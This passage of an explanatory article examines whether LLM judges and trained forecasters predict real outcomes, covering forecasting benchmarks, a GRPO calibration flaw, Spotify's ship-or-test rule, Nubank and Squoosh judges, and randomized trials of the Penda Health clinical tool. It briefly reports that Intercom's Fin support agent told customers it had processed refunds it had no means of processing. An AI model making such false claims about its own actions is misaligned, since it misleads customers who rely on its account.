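The model wrote four forecasts for each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on 500 later questions generated in the same way and on 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

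| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |

The trained model beat an untrained one seven times its size. Some of the improvement may come from learning how often such questions turn out to be true, which requires no insight into any particular event. The model was compared with untrained models and with the median of several forecasts, but a constant forecast at the base rate would also have been a useful comparison.

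The questions were about events days to several weeks ahead, but nobody had to wait for the outcomes because all the events were over before training began. The method resembles using old patient records in this respect, but with the large advantage that the model's forecast could not have changed the event. The recorded outcome is therefore the right one to grade the forecast against.

### A training loop that waits a day

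Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a training loop that waits for real outcomes before updating the model. Each day their system collects about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain day will be 84 or 85°F. At 8 p.m., the model searches the web and makes its predictions, and the system stores each one with the searches and reasoning behind it. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looks up the results, gives each stored prediction a reward equal to its negative Brier score, and uses the completed records to update the model.

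Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They then tested the original models and each day's versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. On a separate benchmark with other kinds of questions, the trained models sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

The models could also look up betting odds while they searched, so they may have learned partly to find and copy other people's forecasts. Han and colleagues leave the effect of this for future work. Copying forecasts would be much less useful for a new treatment plan, because no one is betting on it.

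Even with a delay of one day, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no result at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. That still leaves about 320 outcomes a day, so in two days the system gathers more than the 402 replication outcomes that Chakravorti and colleagues collected from six projects. But discarding late results can bias training if they differ from prompt ones. For instance, a website may take minutes to announce that an event has happened but days to confirm that it hasn't. A hospital has the same problem when it learns of readmissions before it can count successes.

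The update would work less well after two years than after a day, though the software could store the predictions just as easily. The training method makes a model more likely to repeat reasoning that earned a high reward. After a day, the model is almost the same as the one that produced the reasoning, but after two years the developers would probably have replaced it several times.

When a forecasting model is replaced, developers can put the old question to the new model, hide the later news as Turtel and colleagues did, and grade the new answer against the same result. They can't do this with treatment plans, because the outcome reflects the plan the patient followed and can't be used to grade a different one.

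### How a training formula can make forecasts too confident

A reward that favours honest probabilities can still produce overconfident forecasts if the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO, which Nagar and colleagues used for medical questions, rescales rewards by dividing by their standard deviation within a group. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this division leads to overconfidence.

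If an event has an 80% chance, the model's forecasts of 70% and 90% are equally far from that probability, so training should favour neither. The rewards below are negative Brier scores.

| Result | Chance | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90% after subtracting the average | Advantage after also dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.8 | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
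| Event doesn't happen | 0.2 | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | | | | 0 | +0.6 |

Before the division, the 90% forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and these cancel out. The division makes every gain and loss the same size. The 90% forecast then has a net gain because the event usually happens, so training pushes the model towards more extreme predictions.

In general, if q(k) is the true chance of outcome k, the division makes the model aim for a probability proportional to

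q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

where σₖ is the spread of the group's rewards when k happens, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals the true chances only if the spread is the same for every outcome. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one outcome to another.

Ye and colleagues trained the same model with and without the division, under both the Brier score and the log score. With the division, both measures of probability got progressively worse, mostly because calibration did, while the model picked the right outcome about as often as before. Anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The same problem could affect a judge that a hospital trained to predict readmissions, since those are chance events too.

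Ye and colleagues trained their system, AlphaBet, on 1,028 resolved events from the betting site Polymarket. All the forecast dates fell after the public release of the underlying model, GLM-4.5-Air, so the model couldn't have memorised the results. AlphaBet searches only news articles published by a given date. It forecasts the same event on several dates, which turned the 1,028 outcomes into 3,965 training tasks.

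On 230 later events, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the share of correct top choices rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. These Brier scores sum the squared errors over every possible answer, so they can reach 2 and aren't comparable with the 0.25 benchmark. Training on one date per event gave a Brier score of 0.668. The benefit of using several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead (0.072) and smallest in the last three days (0.017). A hospital might similarly ask its judge to predict a patient's outcome from the record on several dates, although all those predictions would still be scored against a single result.

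To find out what AlphaBet had learned, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. When the models saw only the question, it was still better by 0.035, more than half of that advantage. The trained model may have learned how Polymarket questions tend to turn out, which would be of little use elsewhere, or it may have learned to be less confident. It had also learned to find better evidence, but this improved the score by less than 0.02.

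AlphaBet remained much less accurate than the betting market. On average, it assigned the outcome that occurred about two thirds of the probability implied by market prices, up from about half before training.

### From forecasting events to judging treatments

These experiments support part of the hopeful reading, since training on real outcomes can improve a model's predictions, even on questions it has never seen. But judging a treatment or a policy differs from forecasting an event in ways that more training questions would not fix.

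Any number of forecasts can be scored against one result. If a model gives four different probabilities for the temperature in Dallas, a single reading shows which was closest, and training can favour that one. But a patient's result is evidence only about the plan she followed. Having a trained forecaster predict her outcome under the other plans would not solve this, because it could have earned its rewards just by recognising which patients were frail.

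Replication studies are closer to weather forecasts in this respect, because predictions don't affect whether a finding replicates. Researchers can therefore use one experiment to grade every team's score. The difficulty is that each result requires an experiment.

Developers also choose forecasting questions that have clear public answers. FutureWorld, for example, filters out any question that public evidence can't settle. Public evidence often can't settle whether a policy worked. If unemployment falls after a government starts a job-training programme, newspapers will report the fall, but they can't report what unemployment would have been without the programme.

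Public attention may also help the models. Turtel and colleagues suggest that their model did well on Metaculus questions partly because the press covers such events widely. A ward's discharge plans get no press coverage, so a judge would have to rely on the patient's record. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists calibration on unfamiliar kinds of data among the field's unsolved problems.

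Some researchers train models to predict the results of randomized treatment trials. *DeepImagine* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old clinical trial whose result is known and changes one feature at a time until the old trial matches the new one. A language model estimates how each change would affect the result. This consistently beat asking for the new trial's result in one step, though Zheng and colleagues still call such prediction a major challenge. The method works only if the old trials contain good evidence about how each change affects the result, and they may not for a new kind of treatment.

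The wait for outcomes can be long when a forecast is about cause and effect. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* will score forecasts of social-science policy trials that are already under way. It plans to accept forecasts from December 2026 to March 2027. The trials are due to report between March and December 2027, and the winners will be announced in January 2028. A system like FutureWorld could update its model about 365 times between the tournament's opening and the last results.

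## Product experiments that test judges against user behaviour

An A/B test is a randomized trial in which a company gives a new version of a product to some users, keeps the rest on the old version, and compares what the two groups do. The users on the old version provide evidence of what would have happened without the change, which patient records and resolved forecasts lack. Results arrive in days or weeks, and a large company can run hundreds of tests, so if late outcomes can correct a judge at all, they should be able to do so in product experiments.

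So far, companies mostly use judges to decide what to test. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with it shipping a positive result, so using a judge to discard weak ideas early can avoid many experiments. But Spotify doesn't replace the tests with judges. Its teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to protect secondary measures such as session length, crash rates and retention, and no earlier evaluation had flagged those problems. Spotify also recommends running the judge on the data from each A/B test to see whether users did better with the version the judge scored higher. With enough of these comparisons, a company could work out when the judge's score is reliable enough to skip the test.

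### Four kinds of evidence about a judge

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify sets out what a company would need to know before skipping tests. His example is an AI support agent. A judge marks the agent's replies to a set of test questions as correct or incorrect under company policy. The outcome is the resolution rate, the share of customers who neither need a human nor get in touch again within seven days.

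| Level | What developers compare | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single answers | The judge agrees with human labels |
| Cross-system | Whole models | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit | Users within one experiment | Scores and outcomes for the same users |
| Trial | Changes to the product | Score effects and outcome effects of many past changes |

Most validation of judges stops at the first two levels. The decision to ship a change depends on the fourth, trial-level surrogacy.

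A judge can mark every reply exactly as a human expert would, and its scores can still fail to show whether a product change helps users. Suppose one change makes the agent look up a customer's order before replying, and another makes it quote the relevant policy in full. Each raises the share of correct replies by two percentage points, so the judge's score rises equally for both. But after the first change, more customers get their problem solved, while after the second, the replies are so long that more customers give up and ask for a human.

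Unit-level evidence can mislead in a similar way. Schultzberg constructs a case in which every change affects users only through the score, as the surrogate index assumes. But a higher score helps users after some changes and harms them after others, so the size of a score gain doesn't show whether the change helped. He also constructs the opposite case, where the score measures an improvement but isn't how the improvement reaches users. The unit-level condition then fails, yet the effect on the score matches the effect on the outcome for every change. A company can therefore do without the unit-level condition if it has a record of many past changes with both effects measured.

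### When to ship, test or kill a change

Schultzberg turns such a record into a rule with three possible decisions. The company ships a change if the risk that it doesn't help users is at most 10%. It drops the change if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

To calculate the risk, he assumes that the two effects follow a joint normal distribution across changes. If the judge's pass rate moves by x points, the predicted effect on the resolution rate is

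m(x) = μ_Y + [C / (V + σ²)] × (x − μ_S)

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the score and on the outcome. C is the covariance between the two effects, V is the variance of the true score effects, and σ² is the sampling noise in the new score. More noise flattens the slope and pulls the prediction towards μ_Y.

In Schultzberg's example, the average change raises the pass rate by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05 points. The score effects account for 60% of the variance in the outcome effects (R² = 0.6). With his other figures, the slope comes to 0.093, and actual effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. That gives these decisions:

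| Change in judge's pass rate | Predicted change in resolution rate | Chance that the change doesn't help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −0.37 | 96% | Kill |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Test |
| +2 points | +0.19 | 19% | Test |
| +4 points | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The exact thresholds are +2.94 points for shipping and −3.02 for killing. The rule ships 14% of changes, kills 6% and sends the other 80% to an A/B test. Schultzberg chose the R² of 0.6 for illustration. If it were 0.3, the rule would decide only 3% of changes without a test. Even at 0.9 it would decide only 43%, so most changes would still need a test.

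The company also has to estimate these quantities from its own records. Random error in past tests makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In the example, a company that correlated the measured effects would find an R² of about 0.24 instead of 0.6. Schultzberg removes the error by subtracting the known sampling variance of each effect, but the estimate is still rough when the company has few past changes. He simulated a stricter version of the rule, which is meant to ensure that no more than 5% of shipped changes fail to help. The rule exceeded that limit in 20% of simulations with 100 past changes and in 6% with 400.

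The past changes must also be of the same kind as the next one. Suppose a company's model upgrades raise both the score and the outcome, while its cost-cutting changes lower both. Combining the two groups shows a strong relationship between score and outcome, even if the score is useless for choosing between one upgrade and another. Schultzberg gives a case in which R² is zero within each group and 0.81 when the groups are combined. Similarly, a benchmark that correctly ranks weak and strong models may not help in choosing between two prompts.

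A company may not know that its changes fall into different groups. In another simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group with a weak link between score and outcome. The estimated R² was about right for the whole collection, but 26% of the shipped changes failed to help, against a promised limit of 10%.

### A judge that is less accurate on one version

The rule allows for random error in the score, which shrinks as the judge grades more replies, but not for a judge that is more accurate on one version's replies than on the other's.

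Suppose 63% of the old agent's replies are good and 65% of the new agent's are, a true gain of 2 points. The judge passes 90% of good replies (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of bad ones (its specificity). Now suppose its sensitivity is three points lower for the new agent's replies, perhaps because they are written in an unfamiliar style.

| | Old version | New version, same accuracy | New version, lower sensitivity |
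|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are good | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Good replies that pass | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Bad replies that pass | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Judge's pass rate | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Apparent gain | | +1.70 | −0.25 |

A judge that is equally accurate on both versions shrinks the gain by 15%, which does little harm if it shrinks every gain by the same proportion. The less sensitive judge turns a real improvement into an apparent loss. The arithmetic can be split into two parts:

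0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25

The 0.85 is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which the Rogan–Gladen correction also divides by. The second part is the three-point loss of sensitivity, which applies to the 65% of replies that are good. Because good replies are common, this small loss outweighs the improvement. If the judge's sensitivity were instead three points higher on the new version, a change that did nothing would appear to gain 1.95 points. This could happen if the new version used the same underlying model as the judge, because judges are biased towards text like their own.

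Grading more replies with the judge would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer. The company needs human labels on replies from both versions to estimate the judge's accuracy on each. If it knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by no more than three points between versions, then with a measured effect of −0.25 points, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

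### The Upworthy test

Schultzberg tried the whole method on the archive of Upworthy headline experiments that Persson and colleagues used. He excluded tests with too few views and tests from a period when the site's randomization had failed, which left 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. GPT-4o mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was how often people clicked.

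Both effects were measured fairly precisely. Schultzberg estimates that 93% of the variance in the score effects and 74% of the variance in the click effects was real, and the rest was noise. Even so, the score effects accounted for about 2% of the variation in click effects (corrected R² = 0.023). Shipping a headline without a test would have required a gain of 134 points, but the scale stops at 100, so under the rule all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

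The judge's task explains much of this. The judge rated headlines for informativeness, and its instructions favoured those that didn't withhold the point to force a click. Headlines that do withhold it may well get more clicks. Schultzberg acknowledges the mismatch and uses the test to show that his rule blocks a launch when the evidence is weak, as it did here. The result doesn't show that a judge asked about clicks would fail as badly.

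The archive holds 32,487 experiments, of which Schultzberg used 4,873. When he divided his 183 changes into ten types, such as adding a question, each type had only 9 to 27 examples. R² reached 0.15 for one type, but all ten results were consistent with no relationship. Few companies will have hundreds of comparable changes to an AI product. If a company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed an informal check, the correction for noise can subtract too much and make a mediocre judge look perfect.

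### How shipping on scores removes the outcomes

A company that adopts the rule stops collecting some of the evidence behind it. In Schultzberg's example, the company measures outcomes only for changes that move the score by between −3.0 and +2.9 points. Changes that raise the score by more than that go straight to all users, with no comparison group. If developers find ways to raise the score that don't help customers, most of the harm will come from changes that nobody is measuring. Schultzberg proves that the remaining A/B tests are compatible with any failure rate among the changes shipped without a test.

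One simulation modelled a company that considered 150 changes per period. At a certain point, true score gains beyond two points began to reduce the benefit to users. The company's shipping rule continued to approve about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them failed to help, three times the promised limit. A statistical monitor of the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

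His remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship anyway. This is a transport audit in which each fresh label is the result of a whole experiment. Because the sample is random, it represents all the shipped changes. In the example, the audited changes should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average, and a lower figure is a warning. When the simulated company audited 40% of its shipped changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began. The number of shipped changes that failed to help fell from 59 to 23 per run.

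Audits don't have to delay a launch, since the company can ship the change to most users immediately and keep a small group on the old version. But they do reduce the number of A/B tests the company avoids. Of 150 changes, the rule would ship about 20 and kill about 9, avoiding about 29 tests. If the company audits 8 of the 20 it ships, it avoids only about 21, or one in seven. The audits also have to wait for the outcome. If the rule is shipping harmful changes, the company may take some weeks to notice with a seven-day outcome, and would take at least two years with a two-year outcome.

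### Nubank's support agents

The Brazilian digital bank Nubank has compared judge scores with live results for an AI agent that answers customers asking where their bank card is. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven versions of the agent, V0 to V10. V0 could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a human. Later versions gained a step-by-step procedure, delivery tracking and the ability to order a new card.

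The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, checked conversations for specific failures, such as not asking for a complete delivery address. Three of the bank's analysts had labelled examples, and an automatic method rewrote the judge's instructions until its verdicts agreed more closely with theirs. Gupta and colleagues report accuracy for four criteria, on which the judge matched the analysts' majority verdict between 73% and 89% of the time.

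Each version started with 1% of customer traffic. Gupta and colleagues plotted the fall since V0 in the failure rate measured by the judge against the gain in customer satisfaction. Nubank measures satisfaction with a survey after each conversation, subtracting the share of customers who wouldn't recommend the service from the share who would. V8 and V10 had the largest falls in failures, about 20 to 25 points, and the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. V6 barely improved on either measure. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong and conclude that improvement in the judge's scores reliably predicts results with customers.

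This is the right kind of comparison because it sets effects on the score against effects on users, but it is small. Gupta and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. If it were 0.8 across ten versions, the 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95, which covers both a nearly useless judge and an excellent one. The versions are also not independent, because later ones built on earlier ones and all ten comparisons share the same baseline. Scores and satisfaction could therefore rise together over the series even if the judge's scores didn't identify which steps had helped. V6 is some evidence against that explanation, since it came late and did poorly on both measures.

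The evidence is also incomplete. Nubank used the judge's scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows how customers would have reacted to them. The improvement from V0 to an agent that can replace a lost card is also very large. A judge that detects it may still miss the small differences between good prompts, which are the ones left to find in a mature product.

A follow-up, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), used the judge to score simulated conversations. Language models played customers with card problems, and the agent's requests to the bank's systems received invented replies. Across four versions of the agent that Nubank had already deployed, the judge's average scores on simulated conversations had a correlation of 0.74 with its scores on real ones. With only four versions, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur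 by chance about a quarter of the time. Both sets of scores came from the same judge, so the correlation is about how realistic the simulation was and doesn't involve customer outcomes.

Alcobaça and colleagues screened 29 configurations of the agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations before measuring outcomes in A/B tests. They picked a configuration based on an open model, Qwen3.5. It failed less often than the existing agent on two of the judge's four criteria and about equally often on a third. On the fourth, looking up information, it failed 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the existing agent, so they revised its prompt to reduce these failures. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change detectably.

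The new process took 4.4 days per version, compared with 21.2 days for the earlier agent. Some of that gain may come from the team's experience building a similar product. Still, the project is a real example of the hopeful reading. Developers tried dozens of options against a fast judge and used slow evidence only for the finalist. They can't learn this way whether one of the 28 rejected configurations would have pleased customers more.

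A successful A/B test doesn't always check the judge. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix used judges to filter short texts telling viewers why the service had recommended a title. People rated about 300 new explanations a week, and the developers retuned the judges when they drifted from these ratings. In a five-week test with tens of millions of members, viewers who saw explanations watched more titles that were new to them than viewers who saw none. This result supports showing explanations, but it doesn't show whether the judges' standards helped. To learn that, Netflix would have to compare explanations that the judges passed with ones that they rejected, which it may be reluctant to show anyone.

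### Predicting which web page wins

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports the largest direct test of a judge against A/B results. The work was done at Squoosh, a company that sells predictions of which version of a web page will do better. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and most of its findings are unfavourable to the product, which makes them easier to believe.

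The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw screenshots of both versions from 330 finished A/B tests and voted 16 to 20 times on each pair. The new version had won in about 76% of the tests, so a rule that always picked it would be right that often. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's κ was 0.141, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.248.

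Even this small figure may be too high. The cases came from the library of an agency that advises companies on web design. When Dooskin recalculated the statistics, 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant result. On the significant tests alone, κ was 0.108, and the interval included zero. The judge therefore agreed more with the unreliable labels than with the reliable ones, although random labelling errors should have lowered agreement. Dooskin's explanation is that when a test was close, the agency named the winner that conventional wisdom about web design would suggest, and the model had learned the same wisdom.

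The gap between those figures is well within the margin of error, but other results support the same conclusion. Judges with a larger model or a rewritten prompt agreed with the original judge at κ = 0.74 and 0.88 respectively, but each agreed with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests did no better. On 50 tests with significant results, they agreed with each other at κ = 0.53 but with the outcomes at −0.03, which is about chance, so a team could not have used their judgments to check whether this judge predicted outcomes.

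Squoosh's more hopeful finding is that the judge does better when it is confident. When it predicted only on tests where at least 80% of its votes agreed, it covered about half the tests, and κ on the significant ones rose to 0.311. But the interval ran from 0.025 to 0.555, and this was the best of four settings Dooskin examined after seeing the results.

Dooskin then ran a test on 109 other cases, with the method fixed in advance and a stricter condition that all the votes agree. The judge made 33 predictions and got 25 right, or 76%. Always picking the new version would have scored 94%. The judge chose the old version six times and was wrong each time, and it missed the two cases where the old version had won. Its κ was −0.10. The plan had called for about 140 predictions before claiming success, so Dooskin reports that the result neither confirms nor refutes the earlier finding. On the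 31 unanimous predictions that overlapped with an earlier run, the judge gave the same answer every time.

Nubank's judge may have had an easier task. It looked for definite failures in a conversation. If the agent never asked for a customer's address, for example, she was unlikely to get her card. Two professionally designed web pages may differ in ways that matter to shoppers but that nobody can see in a screenshot. If so, retraining the judge on more outcomes can't fix the problem, because the screenshots don't show those differences.

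### Outcomes that arrive after the test

Users respond to some things that don't appear in the text a judge reads. Fin, the support agent of the software company Intercom, got more positive feedback when its developers made it reply more slowly, according to the notes for an episode of the podcast The Experimentation Edge. The developers suspect that a short delay gives the impression of real work. A judge reading the transcripts would have scored both versions the same.

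Users' immediate reactions can also be misleading. When Fin's developers gave it more of the conversation history, it became more helpful but also began making promises it couldn't keep. According to Fin's *why not just ship it*, the agent told customers it had already processed their refunds, which it had no means of doing at the time. A judge that looked for such claims caught the problem, and the company blocked the release for about two months while it fixed the prompt. A customer who believes her refund is on its way may leave satisfied and complain only when the money fails to arrive. An A/B test that ended before then could have favoured the version that made false claims.

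A few monitoring tools now try to feed these later complaints back to the judge. AgentX, for example, lets a company's incident tracker report how a conversation turned out, then compares that report with the judge's verdict at the time. It counts the failures the judge missed and the good conversations the judge wrongly flagged. A language model can then rewrite the judge's criteria, and the tool tests the new criteria on the cases the old ones got wrong and some they got right. This process closely follows the five steps of the loop, but the source is the vendor's documentation, which gives no evidence that the rewritten criteria predict later incidents any better.

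Matching incidents to verdicts tests the judge only on single conversations, so a company could learn that low-scoring conversations lead to more complaints without learning whether a new version that scores higher will lead to fewer. Incident reports also need checking. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* warns that a developer may dismiss a correct alert about a leaked password. The developer may have already replaced the password, accepted the risk, or just wanted to get on with other work.

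## A clinical trial in which rated quality and patient outcomes could be compared

A randomized trial in Kenya measured both how experts rated the care and how the patients fared, which a single medical trial rarely does. The trial used AI Consult, a tool that an earlier study had linked to fewer errors.

AI Consult belongs to Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and treat nearly every kind of illness. As an officer types notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads them in the background and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the officer can ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer still makes the decision. AI Consult works much like a learned judge, except that it grades a person's work instead of an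 AI system's.

An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child whose condition she would have missed without the tool. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started him on medication.

### Physicians found fewer errors

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, when Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

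After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. During that first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could be due to chance, and clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. After Penda coached them and showed them how they compared with colleagues, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%.

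The colours also correlated with the physicians' opinions. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's last colour for treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green.

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda called patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

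Another result shows how such reports can mislead when used as late outcomes. Patients who had received a drug that the physicians considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that these patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. Recalibrating a judge to this outcome would teach it to favour inappropriate prescriptions.

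### The randomized trial

The Gates Foundation then funded a trial at Penda to measure patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers, assigning 52 of them to work with AI Consult. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025.

Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which reported events counted. They also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

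The results below are adjusted odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Measure | Odds ratio, AI against control | 95% interval | Which direction is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 | higher |
| Experts rate the notes comprehensive | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 | higher |
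| Experts rate the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 | higher |
| Patient reports high satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 | higher |
| Treatment fails within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 | lower |
| Patient dies or goes into hospital | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 | lower |

The experts clearly preferred the care recorded by officers who had the tool, but there was no statistically significant difference in patient outcomes. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

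The outcome depends partly on expert opinion, because the panel that rated the notes also decided whether a missed diagnosis or a bad prescription counted as a failure. It is still a firmer measure than the ratings, since the panel was judging events found during follow-up, using summaries that omitted the patient's group.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The raw odds ratio is therefore about 1.08, which slightly favours the control group, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the AI group.

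The likeliest reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, whatever the officers do, the AI group started at a disadvantage. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

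| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 20 of 500 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 5 of 500 fail (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 fail (1.3%) |
| Both clinics together | 35 of 1,500 fail (2.3%) | 33 of 1,500 fail (2.2%) |

Patients in the tool group do about a quarter better at each clinic but slightly worse overall, because most of them attend the clinic with sicker patients. Agweyu and colleagues' model in effect compares patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between officers, so one busy officer whose patients do badly has less influence on its estimate than on the raw rates.

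The paper does not explain the gap, but its estimates for individual clinics fit this account, since 14 of the 16 favour the tool. This is weaker support than 14 independent estimates would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the others.

### What the interval leaves open

The adjusted interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. These results roughly rule out a halving of failures, the effect the trial was designed to detect.

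If the physicians' ratings in the 2025 study predicted outcomes perfectly, 13% fewer treatment errors would mean 13% fewer treatment failures, and the odds ratio would be about 0.87. If the ratings had nothing to do with outcomes and the tool made no difference to patients, the odds ratio would be 1. Both values are well inside the interval, so the trial gives no reason to think the ratings were wrong and little reason to rely on them. Distinguishing an odds ratio of 0.87 from 1 would take roughly 64,000 patients per group, or about three years at this trial's enrollment rate.

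Even a trial of that size would give only one comparison between an effect on ratings and an effect on outcomes. Establishing trial-level surrogacy takes many such comparisons. Schultzberg's rule was still unreliable with 100, and a clinic network could hardly run that many trials.

The raters here were also people. To replace them with a learned judge, a developer would need evidence that the judge's scores reflect the experts' ratings and that those ratings reflect outcomes.

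Researchers could use the trial's records to study a narrower question, whether the patients whose care experts rated poorly were the ones whose treatment failed. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings, the tool's colours and the outcomes within a year of publication. With a failure rate of 2%, the 2,000 rated visits should include only about 40 failures. An AUC calculated from these visits would have a margin of error of about ±0.09, which is small enough to recognise a very good predictor but too large to measure a mediocre one.

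### Better notes or better care?

The experts rated officers' written notes, which AI Consult also works on. It prompts officers for missing details, and those in the trial could copy its suggestions into the record. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. Some of the improvement in ratings may therefore come from fuller descriptions of care that patients would have received anyway.

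The trial's data on particular decisions are consistent with this. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly for fever, wrongly prescribed malaria drugs, or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. But some of these comparisons were small, with 315 patients for antibiotics and 59 for malaria drugs. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, so the tool probably changed some prescriptions. That saving was larger than the 4 cents per patient that the model cost to run.

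Better decisions could also have had too small an effect on average outcomes for the trial to detect. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 of those cases and ignored it in 232. Many illnesses seen in clinics get better by themselves, as the trial's co-author Alastair Denniston points out, so even a much better decision may not change the patient's outcome. Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear; the child Njeri referred, for example, may eventually need surgery.

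One way to separate better notes from better care is to use raters who have met the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians who examined and treated the same patients then assessed both versions without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions. Academic physicians later reviewed some of the notes, so ratings based on notes alone could be compared with ratings by physicians who saw the patient.

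### Two weeks of waiting in a 58-week calendar

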